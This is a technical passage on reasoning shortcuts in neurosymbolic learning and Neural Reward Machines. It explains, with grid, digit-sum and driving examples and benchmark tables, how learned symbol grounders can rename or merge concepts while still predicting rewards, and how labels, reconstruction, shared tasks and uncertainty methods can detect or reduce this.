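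These counts assume that the grounder gives the same symbol to all empty cells. A real network could label some of them "gem" and others "empty". If the grid has 30 cells, 27 of them are either empty or contain the gem, and the unordered task allows either label for each. About 800 million labelings (6 × 2²⁷) therefore give the correct reward every time.

### Finding unremovable shortcuts automatically

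Larger machines are hard to analyse by hand. A brute-force program could check for every map whether the machine still gives the same rewards on every string, but each check is slow. Umili and colleagues' algorithm tests short strings first.

1. Give every map its own list of test strings, which at first contains only the strings of length one.
2. For each string x on the list, run the machine on x and on α(x). If the rewards differ, discard the map. Longer strings can't rescue it, because the mismatch would still be there.
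3. For the remaining maps, extend each string by one symbol in every possible way, with two exceptions. If both runs have reached states that the machine can never leave, stop extending the string. If a symbol would leave both runs in the states they are already in, skip that symbol.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no list grows. The maps that remain are the identity and the unremovable shortcuts.

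On the unordered task, strings of length one reduce the 3,125 maps to 108. These maps send each of the three item symbols to an item symbol and each of the other two symbols to one of those two, but they may still send two items to the same symbol. Strings of length two rule out the maps that do this. For example, if a map sends both the pickaxe and the door to "door", the string "pickaxe, door" gets the reward for one item when it should get the reward for two. This leaves the 24 maps from the count above, and longer strings don't rule out any more.

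If the only reward came at the end, strings of length one and two would rule out no maps, because no string that short can complete the task. Strings of length three would leave the same 24 maps. The graded reward therefore helps an agent by exposing mistakes on shorter walks, but it doesn't make any more symbols groundable in this task.

The table shows results for the eight tasks in the RL experiments, all of which use five symbols. The letters a, b, c and d stand for different items. The factors in the second column follow from the same reasoning as in the grid, and their products match the counts the algorithm found.

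| Task | Maps that fit | Algorithm | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a and b | 2! × 3³ = 54 | 0.20 s | 270 s |
| Visit a, b and c | 3! × 2² = 24 | 1.02 s | 668 s |
| Visit a, then b | 3³ = 27 | 0.18 s | 214 s |
| Visit a, then b, and c at any time | 2² = 4 | 0.88 s | 586 s |
| Visit a and b, never c | 2! × 2² = 8 | 0.20 s | 416 s |
| Visit a and b, never c or d | 2! × 2² = 8 | 0.18 s | 432 s |
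| Visit a, then b, never c | 2² = 4 | 0.19 s | 370 s |
| Visit a, then b, never c or d | 2² = 4 | 0.19 s | 382 s |

The four tasks without forbidden items have an average of 27.3 maps that fit, and the four with forbidden items have an average of 6. The algorithm took an average of 0.6 seconds on the first group and 0.2 seconds on the second, while brute force took 434.6 and 399.7 seconds.

Forbidding a second item doesn't lower the count. If only c is forbidden, the two symbols that have no effect are interchangeable. If d is also forbidden, only one symbol has no effect, but c and d become interchangeable because stepping on either leads to the same failure state.

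Umili and colleagues describe these counts as relatively low, since 27 is less than 1% of 3,125, but the 2026 overview, which Umili co-wrote, describes the number of shortcuts in the same kind of task as extremely high. A designer who needs correct names needs a count of 1. All eight tasks have higher counts, so none of them makes all five symbols groundable, even with unlimited data. The counts don't measure how likely training is to end in a shortcut, which depends on the network and the data.

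The algorithm's stopping rules suit tasks that end and machines that often stay in the same state. If the agent had to patrol the same rooms forever, the machine would keep changing state, so the strings would never stop growing. A program could instead track which pairs of machine states the two runs can reach together. A machine with eight states has at most 64 such pairs, so this search always ends.

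### Shortcuts that more data would remove

A real agent never sees every possible string. In the earlier count for single walks, 48 ways of labelling the five images in the six-move walk fit the graded reward. Of these, 24 are unremovable, and the other 24 give the empty cell the same label as the lava or the door. This mistake has no effect on this walk because the agent reaches the empty cell after visiting both items, so the cell counts as a repeat visit, which doesn't advance the machine. A walk that crossed the empty cell first would expose the mistake, because the machine would advance while the actual reward stayed the same.

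An agent that has learned a good route may stop producing such walks. If it takes the same six moves in every episode, it can collect thousands of episodes without ruling out any of the 24 removable shortcuts.

In an example from Marconato and colleagues' overview, the training data contain the digit sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The table gives two of the incorrect readings of the digits that fit both sums.

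| True digit | Renaming | Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 4 |

Sixty readings fit these two sums, because the network can split 9 into two digits in ten ways and 5 in six ways. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading. The first fixes the reading of 5, which then fixes 4 and 3, and the 3 fixes 2. More generally, two copies of a digit d add up to 2d, so a data set with all ten such pairs determines every digit. If a network reads digits one at a time, the right extra examples can therefore remove every shortcut in this task.

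In their 2023 experiments, Marconato and colleagues trained models on only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Many even pairs have the same sum as an odd pair, such as 4 + 8 and 3 + 9, so the models could swap even and odd digits and still predict every training sum. The three systems reached F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.99 on the sums but got almost every digit wrong, scoring no higher than 0.003 on the digits, even though all the models read each digit separately.

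### Shortcuts as a constraint problem

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) ask the same question about tasks that consist of a list of constraints. Each kind of input must receive a label, the constraints limit which labels can occur together, and the task is free of shortcuts if exactly one assignment of labels satisfies every constraint. Most of their theory assumes that every label belongs to exactly one kind of input, which rules out collapses.

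In their first example, four kinds of image should be labeled 0, 1, 2 and 3. One constraint requires the labels of the first and last kinds to add up to 3, and the other requires the same of the middle two. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy both constraints, and the seven incorrect ones are shortcuts. Because the constraints have no image in common, the labels within one pair can be swapped without affecting the other pair.

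Takemura and colleagues prove that if a task has no shortcuts, swapping two labels always breaks its rule. They also prove that checking swaps isn't enough to rule out shortcuts. Their counterexample has three kinds of image and requires each label to be one more than the label before it, with 0 following 2. The assignments (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all satisfy this rule. Swapping two labels in any of them breaks it, but shifting all three labels by one gives another valid assignment.

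The same thing can happen with a reward machine. Suppose the agent may start its round at any item and earns a reward whenever it goes from the pickaxe to the lava, from the lava to the door, or from the door to the pickaxe. A grounder that labelled the pickaxe "lava", the lava "door" and the door "pickaxe" would still predict every reward correctly, although one that swapped only two of the labels would not.

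Takemura and colleagues also show that deciding whether a task is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete and that counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, so probably no efficient algorithm can do either for every task. A logic solver still searched each of eight benchmark tasks in about half a second or less, with a limit of 10,000 shortcuts per task. It found 35 shortcuts in a version of the task with even and odd pairs, but one when every label had to be used exactly once. This one-to-one requirement removed all shortcuts in two of the eight tasks. In the grid, it would remove the 12 collapses and leave the 11 renamings.

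In the two driving tasks, each with 21 symbols, the solver reached its limit of 10,000 with or without this requirement. These searches represented each task with only a few artificial examples, and a full training set could rule out many of the shortcuts.

### One task or several

An unremovable shortcut does no harm as long as the agent has only the one task. By definition, it leaves the rewards on every walk unchanged, so every policy has the same return as before. The image and the machine state together also remain Markovian.

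The 2026 overview says the shortcuts are harmless in single tasks because they only rename symbols and never merge them. This is true of the three items the agent has to visit, but 12 of the 24 maps for the unordered task merge the gem with the empty cells. These maps are still harmless because the task ignores both.

A map that fits the original task can give the wrong rewards when a designer keeps the trained grounder and writes a new machine for it. Of the 24 maps that fit the unordered task, only 4 still give the right rewards if the new machine requires a specific order, and only 6 do if it forbids the gem. Only 8 work even for the simpler task of visiting the pickaxe, because the others assign the name "pickaxe" to the lava or the door.

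Suppose the designer adds G ¬gem and the grounder labels both the gem and the empty cells "empty". The machine never detects a violation, so an agent that takes the six-move walk, which starts by stepping on the gem, receives its full reward. If the grounder labels them both "gem", the first step onto an empty cell counts as a failure. That step also counts as a failure if the grounder has only swapped the two labels, but the designer can fix this by writing G ¬empty instead. No formula can fix the first two cases, where the gem and the empty cells share a label.

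The best-known example of this danger, used in both the 2023 paper and the 2026 overview, is an autonomous ambulance. A car learns to stop whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its network classifies pedestrians as red lights, but its decisions are still correct because the car must stop for both. If the same network is then used in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could fail to stop for pedestrians.

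| Scene | Symbol from the network | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | red light | stops, correctly | drives on, correctly |
| Pedestrian | red light | stops, correctly | drives on, wrongly |

The ambulance is a thought experiment, but Marconato and colleagues also trained a system on real driving scenes with 21 symbols, such as whether the road is clear. Trained only on the correct actions, it reached an average F1 score of 0.71 on the actions and 0.39 on the symbols. For some actions, the network gave the same combination of symbols to every scene in which that action was correct. A network trained on labels for the symbols scored 0.60 on them, so much of the error comes from the difficulty of the images. Shortcuts probably explain much of the rest.

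Further training can spread the mistake. The overview describes a car that already confuses pedestrians with red lights and then has to learn to stop at stop signs. Since all three lead to the same action, the network may start to classify stop signs as red lights too.

Formal verification may not catch the error either. A proof that the vehicle always stops for pedestrians needs a definition of "pedestrian". If that definition comes from the same network, the proof covers only the scenes that the network labels "pedestrian". The vehicle could pass the check and still drive on when the network fails to label a person in the road.

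## Testing and correcting what learned symbols mean

To find out whether "pedestrian" or "door" has the right meaning, a designer can label a sample of images by hand and compare. For each proposition, let TP be the number of images where the grounder correctly reports it, FP the number where it reports it wrongly, and FN the number where it misses it. Then

precision = TP / (TP + FP) and recall = TP / (TP + FN).

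The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, but low precision and low recall have different consequences. If recall for "lava" is low, violations of G ¬lava go unnoticed, whereas low precision makes the agent avoid harmless cells.

### A rare error behind good averages

Suppose the grid task forbids touching lava. An episode scores 1 if the agent completes the task without touching lava, and −1 if it touches lava. The layout changes every episode, and a little of the lava is in shadow, which the grounder wrongly labels as empty cells. The agent trains on rewards calculated from the grounder's labels, so it learns to avoid bright lava and walk straight across shaded lava. The table compares 10,000 images from random walks with 10,000 from the trained agent (1,000 episodes of ten moves).

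| | Random walks | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Images with the agent on lava | 400 | 10 |
| Lava images labelled "lava" | 380 | 0 |
| Other images labelled "lava" | 10 | 0 |
| Accuracy over all images | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| Recall for "lava" | 95% | 0% |

The agent avoids the lava that the grounder detects, so the only lava left on its path is what the grounder misses. The grounder's accuracy rises while its recall falls to zero. The true average return is 0.98, but the return calculated from the grounder's labels is a perfect 1. A designer therefore has to measure recall on the states that the trained policy visits, and again after any retraining.

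Rare propositions also need deliberate sampling. A grounder with 99% recall has about a 5% chance of detecting lava in all of 300 lava images, so it takes roughly 300 lava images without a miss to be confident that recall is above 99%. The trained agent steps on lava in one of every 1,000 images, so collecting 300 lava images from its ordinary behaviour would take about 300,000 images.

### Swaps, collapses and changed rules

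A confusion matrix shows which mistakes the grounder makes. If the grounder swaps two symbols, the large entries for those symbols lie off the diagonal. If it merges two, one column may be empty. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) measures merging with a collapse score, 1 − p/m, where m is the number of columns and p is the number with at least one non-zero entry. The network that read two bits from their parity used two of its four columns, so it scores 0.5. A pure swap scores 0, and a single stray prediction is enough to make an otherwise empty column count as used.

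Without labels, a designer can train several grounders until all predict the rewards well, then check whether they agree. In the unordered grid task, different grounders may classify the door as "door", "pickaxe" or "lava". If they split evenly, the entropy of their averaged output is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Disagreement reveals an ambiguous symbol, but grounders that agree can still be wrong, since they may all have learned the same shortcut.

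Changing the environment can also test a grounder. Moving the door, for example, exposes one that has only memorised positions. *Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (Prabhakar, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of objects in the Atari game Seaquest. Its agent, which learned from recordings of human play, scored higher than purely neural agents. The paper reports game scores but not the accuracy of individual propositions, so the test shows that the policy could handle the changes but not that the symbols were correct.

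### Results on rsbench

Bortolotti and colleagues built their measures into rsbench, a collection of tasks that allow shortcuts. It includes a program, countrss, that counts the shortcuts before any training. For three bits with the rule "all three are 1", countrss finds six readings that fit a complete data set, one for each order of the bits. For parity it finds 24, because the network can also flip any two bits. With only one training example, the count for parity rises to 192.

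The table shows average F1 scores over ten runs on three tasks. In the digit task, models learn from sums of two even or two odd digits. In Kand-Logic, they decide whether images of coloured shapes follow the same pattern. In SDD-OIA, they choose safe driving actions in computer-generated traffic scenes. The last column reports a test of the earlier ambulance example, with new rules that allow the vehicle to cross red lights in an emergency.

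| Model | Digits: sums / symbols | Kand-Logic: answers / symbols | SDD-OIA: actions / symbols | SDD-OIA: actions, new rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 0.94 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 0.66 / 0.05 | 0.77 / 0.35 | 0.82 / 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Plain network | 0.57 / 0.07 | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.93 / 0.44 | 0.47 |
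| CLIP | 0.62 / 0.04 | 0.99 / 0.32 | 0.90 / 0.43 | 0.81 |

DeepProbLog reasons with given rules using probabilities, while Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic. The concept bottleneck model learns its own rules, and its symbol scores are better because it was the only model given some symbol labels. The plain network and CLIP, a pretrained vision-language model, have no explicit symbols, so Bortolotti and colleagues extracted them afterwards with a method that adds noise. These two models also have no rules to replace, so their scores in the last column are hard to compare with the others.

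### Direct labels and reconstruction

According to Bortolotti and colleagues, labelling the symbols themselves is the only general remedy sure to work. This adds a term to the training loss that penalises every wrong symbol in the labelled images. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) calculate how many labels are needed when a network reads three bits at once and learns only from their parity. Each parity has four combinations of bits, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 readings fit without symbol labels, as in the earlier parity test, and each labelled combination divides that number by 4.

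They also consider reconstruction, which adds a decoder that has to rebuild the input from the symbols. If two combinations had the same reading, the decoder would get the same symbols for both and couldn't rebuild both inputs. Each combination therefore needs its own reading, and the count falls to 4! × 4! = 576. Their formulas give the following numbers.

| Labelled combinations (of 8) | Readings left, labels only | Readings left, labels and reconstruction |
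|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65,536 | 576 |
| 2 (one per parity) | 4,096 | 36 |
| 4 (two per parity) | 256 | 4 |
| 6 (three per parity) | 16 | 1 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 |

Perfect reconstruction provably removes every collapse, but it can't remove a renaming, because a decoder can draw a door from the symbol "pickaxe" as well as from the symbol "door". In the unordered grid task, perfect reconstruction would leave 12 of the 24 maps. Labels can remove both kinds of error, but the number needed grows in proportion to the number of combinations, which doubles with each added bit.

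The guarantee for reconstruction also assumes that the network keeps the symbols separate from other visual details. In a grid where the items never move, one such detail, the agent's position, is enough to redraw the whole picture, so the decoder could ignore the symbols and reconstruction would not constrain them. Real traffic scenes pose a different problem, because rebuilding a pedestrian requires separating the person from the background, which is hard to do from raw pixels.

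Marconato and colleagues tested both remedies on the task with even and odd digit pairs, along with an entropy term that encourages the network to use all symbols equally often. The third system in the table, semantic loss, penalises a network for breaking the rules. The numbers are F1 scores on the digits.

| Added to training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
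| nothing | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| reconstruction | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| entropy | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.539 |
| labels | 0.001 | 0.215 | 0.002 |
| labels and reconstruction | 0.019 | 0.615 | 0.002 |
| labels and entropy | 0.880 | 0.415 | 0.986 |
| all three | 0.962 | 0.472 | 0.985 |

No single addition was enough. One possible reason is that the researchers chose the training settings by accuracy on the sums, which doesn't measure whether the individual digits are correct. The entropy term suits digits, which are about equally common, but it would work badly on the grid, where the agent mostly sees empty cells. The term would push the grounder to label many of those cells as something else.

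On real driving scenes, adding symbol labels to DeepProbLog raised the F1 score on the symbols from 0.39 to 0.61 but lowered the F1 score on the actions from 0.71 to 0.68. The symbols for turning left still collapsed, because many images had wrong labels for those symbols.

### Making a few labels go further

With prototypes, one labelled image can help label many others. The network turns each image into a list of features, and a symbol's prototype is the average of the features of its labelled examples. The closer a new image is to a symbol's prototype, the more probable that symbol is for the image. If an image is at distance 1 from the door prototype and 3 from the pickaxe prototype, a softmax over the negative distances gives "door" a probability of e⁻¹ / (e⁻¹ + e⁻³), or 88%.

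*Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) used one labelled example per symbol to raise DeepProbLog's F1 score on the symbols from 0.04 to 0.96 in the digit task and from 0.25 to 0.94 in Kand-Logic. In theory, if the images of each symbol form separate clusters, one labelled prototype per symbol removes as many shortcuts as labelling everything. Marconato and colleagues warn in their overview that symbols without a distinct appearance may not form such clusters, and they list the method as failing to prevent all shortcuts in real driving scenes.

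It also matters which images a person labels. In the example by Takemura and colleagues with four kinds of image and eight possible assignments, two labels are enough. The first leaves two possible assignments, and the second leaves one. In the unordered grid task, labels for the pickaxe and the lava also determine the door's symbol, because the three items must have different symbols. The gem and the empty cells each need their own label, so four labels reduce the 24 maps to one. This assumes that the grounder gives all images of the same thing the same symbol.

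Takemura and colleagues automated the process. Their program finds a shortcut, picks a symbol that the shortcut gets wrong, fixes that symbol at its correct value, and repeats. It needed one or two fixed values in each of four digit tasks and eight in a simplified Kand-Logic. In the real driving task, it had to fix all 21 symbols. It did not succeed on SDD-OIA within 100 rounds, which is odd because each round permanently fixes one of the task's 21 symbols. The failure may come from the implementation or the encoding.

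### Several tasks with one grounder

When several tasks share a grounder, its symbols must fit all of them. Marconato and colleagues prove that this has the same effect as training on a single task that combines all the rules. In the grid, the fixed-order task and the unordered task that forbids the gem each allow several maps, but only the correct map fits both.

In one experiment, three systems were given three pairs of digits. They scored about 0 on the digits after training on the sums alone, between 0.38 and 0.78 after training on the products alone, and at least 0.98 after training on both together.

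The choice of tasks matters. In the earlier example, 60 readings fit the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5.

| What the network has to predict | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| sum | 60 |
| sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| sum and product | 4 |
| all three | 1 |

The overview by Marconato and colleagues states that the sum and the product together leave only the correct reading. This is wrong, because swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither the sum nor the product. Adding the comparison settles the order. A designer can run this kind of count before collecting data for a new task.

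### One object at a time

Reading each object separately removed every shortcut from the earlier tests with three bits and with all digit pairs. This works best when the same network reads every object, because with a separate network for each bit, two of the three networks could still flip their bits without changing the parity.

Symbol errors can also be bounded when the training examples are limited in number but still cover the full variety of cases. Suppose one network reads k objects separately, and k copies of one symbol never give the same answer as k copies of another. The error rate on the symbols is then at most proportional to the k-th root of the error rate on the answers. With two digits and 1% wrong sums, the root is 10%, so the error rate on the digits can still be much higher than on the sums.

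Processing each object separately doesn't help if the shortcut treats every object the same way, as in the task with even and odd pairs. In driving scenes, the system must also detect the objects first, which can introduce more errors.

### Reporting doubt about a meaning

If some shortcuts remain, the grounder's probabilities could at least show which symbols are in doubt, but ordinary training discourages this. For example, a grounder might give the pickaxe and the door a 50% chance of each name. A Neural Reward Machine treats the two labels as independent, so after visits to both items it would assign only a 50% probability to having seen two different items. The loss on that reward would be −log 0.5, or about 0.69. A grounder that confidently swaps the names has a loss of 0, so training favours a confident answer whether or not it is right.

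A method called bears avoids this problem by training five to ten networks and rewarding them for finding different solutions. Each network is confident and consistent, but their average is uncertain wherever the meanings they learn differ. In a driving task, the networks would disagree about pedestrians and red lights but agree about green lights. NeSyDM gets a similar result from a single diffusion model, which fills in the symbols step by step, so one symbol can depend on another. Marconato and colleagues report that NeSyDM's confidence reflects its accuracy at least as well as that of bears.

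Neither method is guaranteed to remove a shortcut. They are mainly useful for choosing which images a person should label, and they worked better for this than an ordinary model's confidence. But if all the networks in bears learn the same wrong meaning, their average prediction will look certain.

### Concept leakage

Many grounders output a probability, which can carry information beyond what the proposition's name describes. Researchers call this concept leakage. Suppose the image shows whether a door is locked, but the vocabulary has no proposition for this. The grounder returns 0.95 for "door" at an open door and 0.75 at a locked one. With a threshold of 0.5, both labels are correct, so precision, recall and the confusion matrix show no errors. A policy that receives the probability can still learn to turn back at 0.75, and a person reading the log couldn't tell why.

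Let C be the true value of the proposition, Ĉ the grounder's output and Z some other fact. The output leaks information about Z if the conditional mutual information I(Ĉ; Z | C) is above 0, meaning that the output helps to predict Z even when C is known. If half the doors are locked, the output in this example reveals one bit whenever the agent is at a door.

To detect this, a designer can collect images of the agent at the door and train a small classifier to predict "locked" from the grounder's output alone. If the classifier beats the best constant guess on new images, the output leaks information about the lock. This test only works for facts the designer thinks to check. A broader test is to round the outputs to 0 or 1 and run the policy again. A lower return suggests that the policy used the extra information, although it may also have legitimately used the grounder's uncertainty.

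Prabhakar and colleagues deliberately add extra information to their symbols. They multiply each proposition's probability by a weight for how much a human player would look at the objects involved. A low value for "the enemy is close" can mean that the enemy is far away or that a person would be looking elsewhere. The average score in the game Asterix rose from 2,519 to 6,308, so extra information can improve a policy while making its symbols harder to interpret.

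Neural Reward Machines have the same weakness because they pass a list of probabilities to the policy. Pannacci and colleagues' multi-task agent uses only the most likely symbol, which prevents leaks through the exact probabilities. But a grounder for the unordered task could still reveal the agent's position by labeling empty cells on the left "gem" and those on the right "empty".

### Which remedies have been tried with RL agents

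The experiments on prototypes, reconstruction, bears and NeSyDM described here used image classification or simple bit tasks. In RL, Pannacci and colleagues' experiments with changing layouts give the most direct support, which is for sharing a grounder across tasks. Li and colleagues trained their RL agents' classifier on direct labels, but they labelled every step of 5,000 random walks, far more than a few examples per symbol. Shindo and colleagues used rough Python definitions to keep "left" and "right" from swapping.

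Marconato and colleagues describe two RL systems that split the image of a small grid into 25 patches, one per cell, and classify each patch separately. Neither system showed shortcuts, but one also had pretrained shape detectors and the other had extra knowledge of the environment, so it is unclear how much classifying the patches separately helped.

Results from image classification on fixed data sets may not carry over to RL, where the images an agent sees change as its policy improves. Labels from early exploration may therefore not cover situations that matter later, such as the shaded lava.

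### Whether to accept wrong names

There is a good case for leaving a renaming uncorrected if the grounder will be used only for the task it was trained on, because correcting it would require labels without raising the return. A person can also rename the symbols later, provided the grounder hasn't merged any that matter. Merging is sometimes useful. The overview describes follow-up work on learnable Neural Reward Machines that uses shortcut detection to find symbols and machine states the task doesn't need, which makes the learned machine smaller and easier to read.

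Designers usually want symbols for more than one purpose. They may also add a safety rule, read the log or give the agent a new task, and each of these uses relies on the symbols meaning what their names suggest. High return on the original task is not evidence that the symbols will work for these other uses. Some mistakes are also much more harmful than others. Confusing a red light with a stop sign rarely matters, but confusing a red light with a pedestrian could kill someone, and counting shortcuts gives both mistakes the same weight.

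The stronger argument for accepting wrong names therefore applies to renamings in a single task where no human reads the symbols. In other cases, it makes sense to use the first labels for distinctions that the task ignores but a later rule might need. In the unordered grid task, one label for the gem and one for the empty cells would rule out all the collapses and leave six maps, the correct one and five renamings. The designer could then forbid the gem immediately and wait to name the pickaxe, the lava and the door until a task treats them differently.
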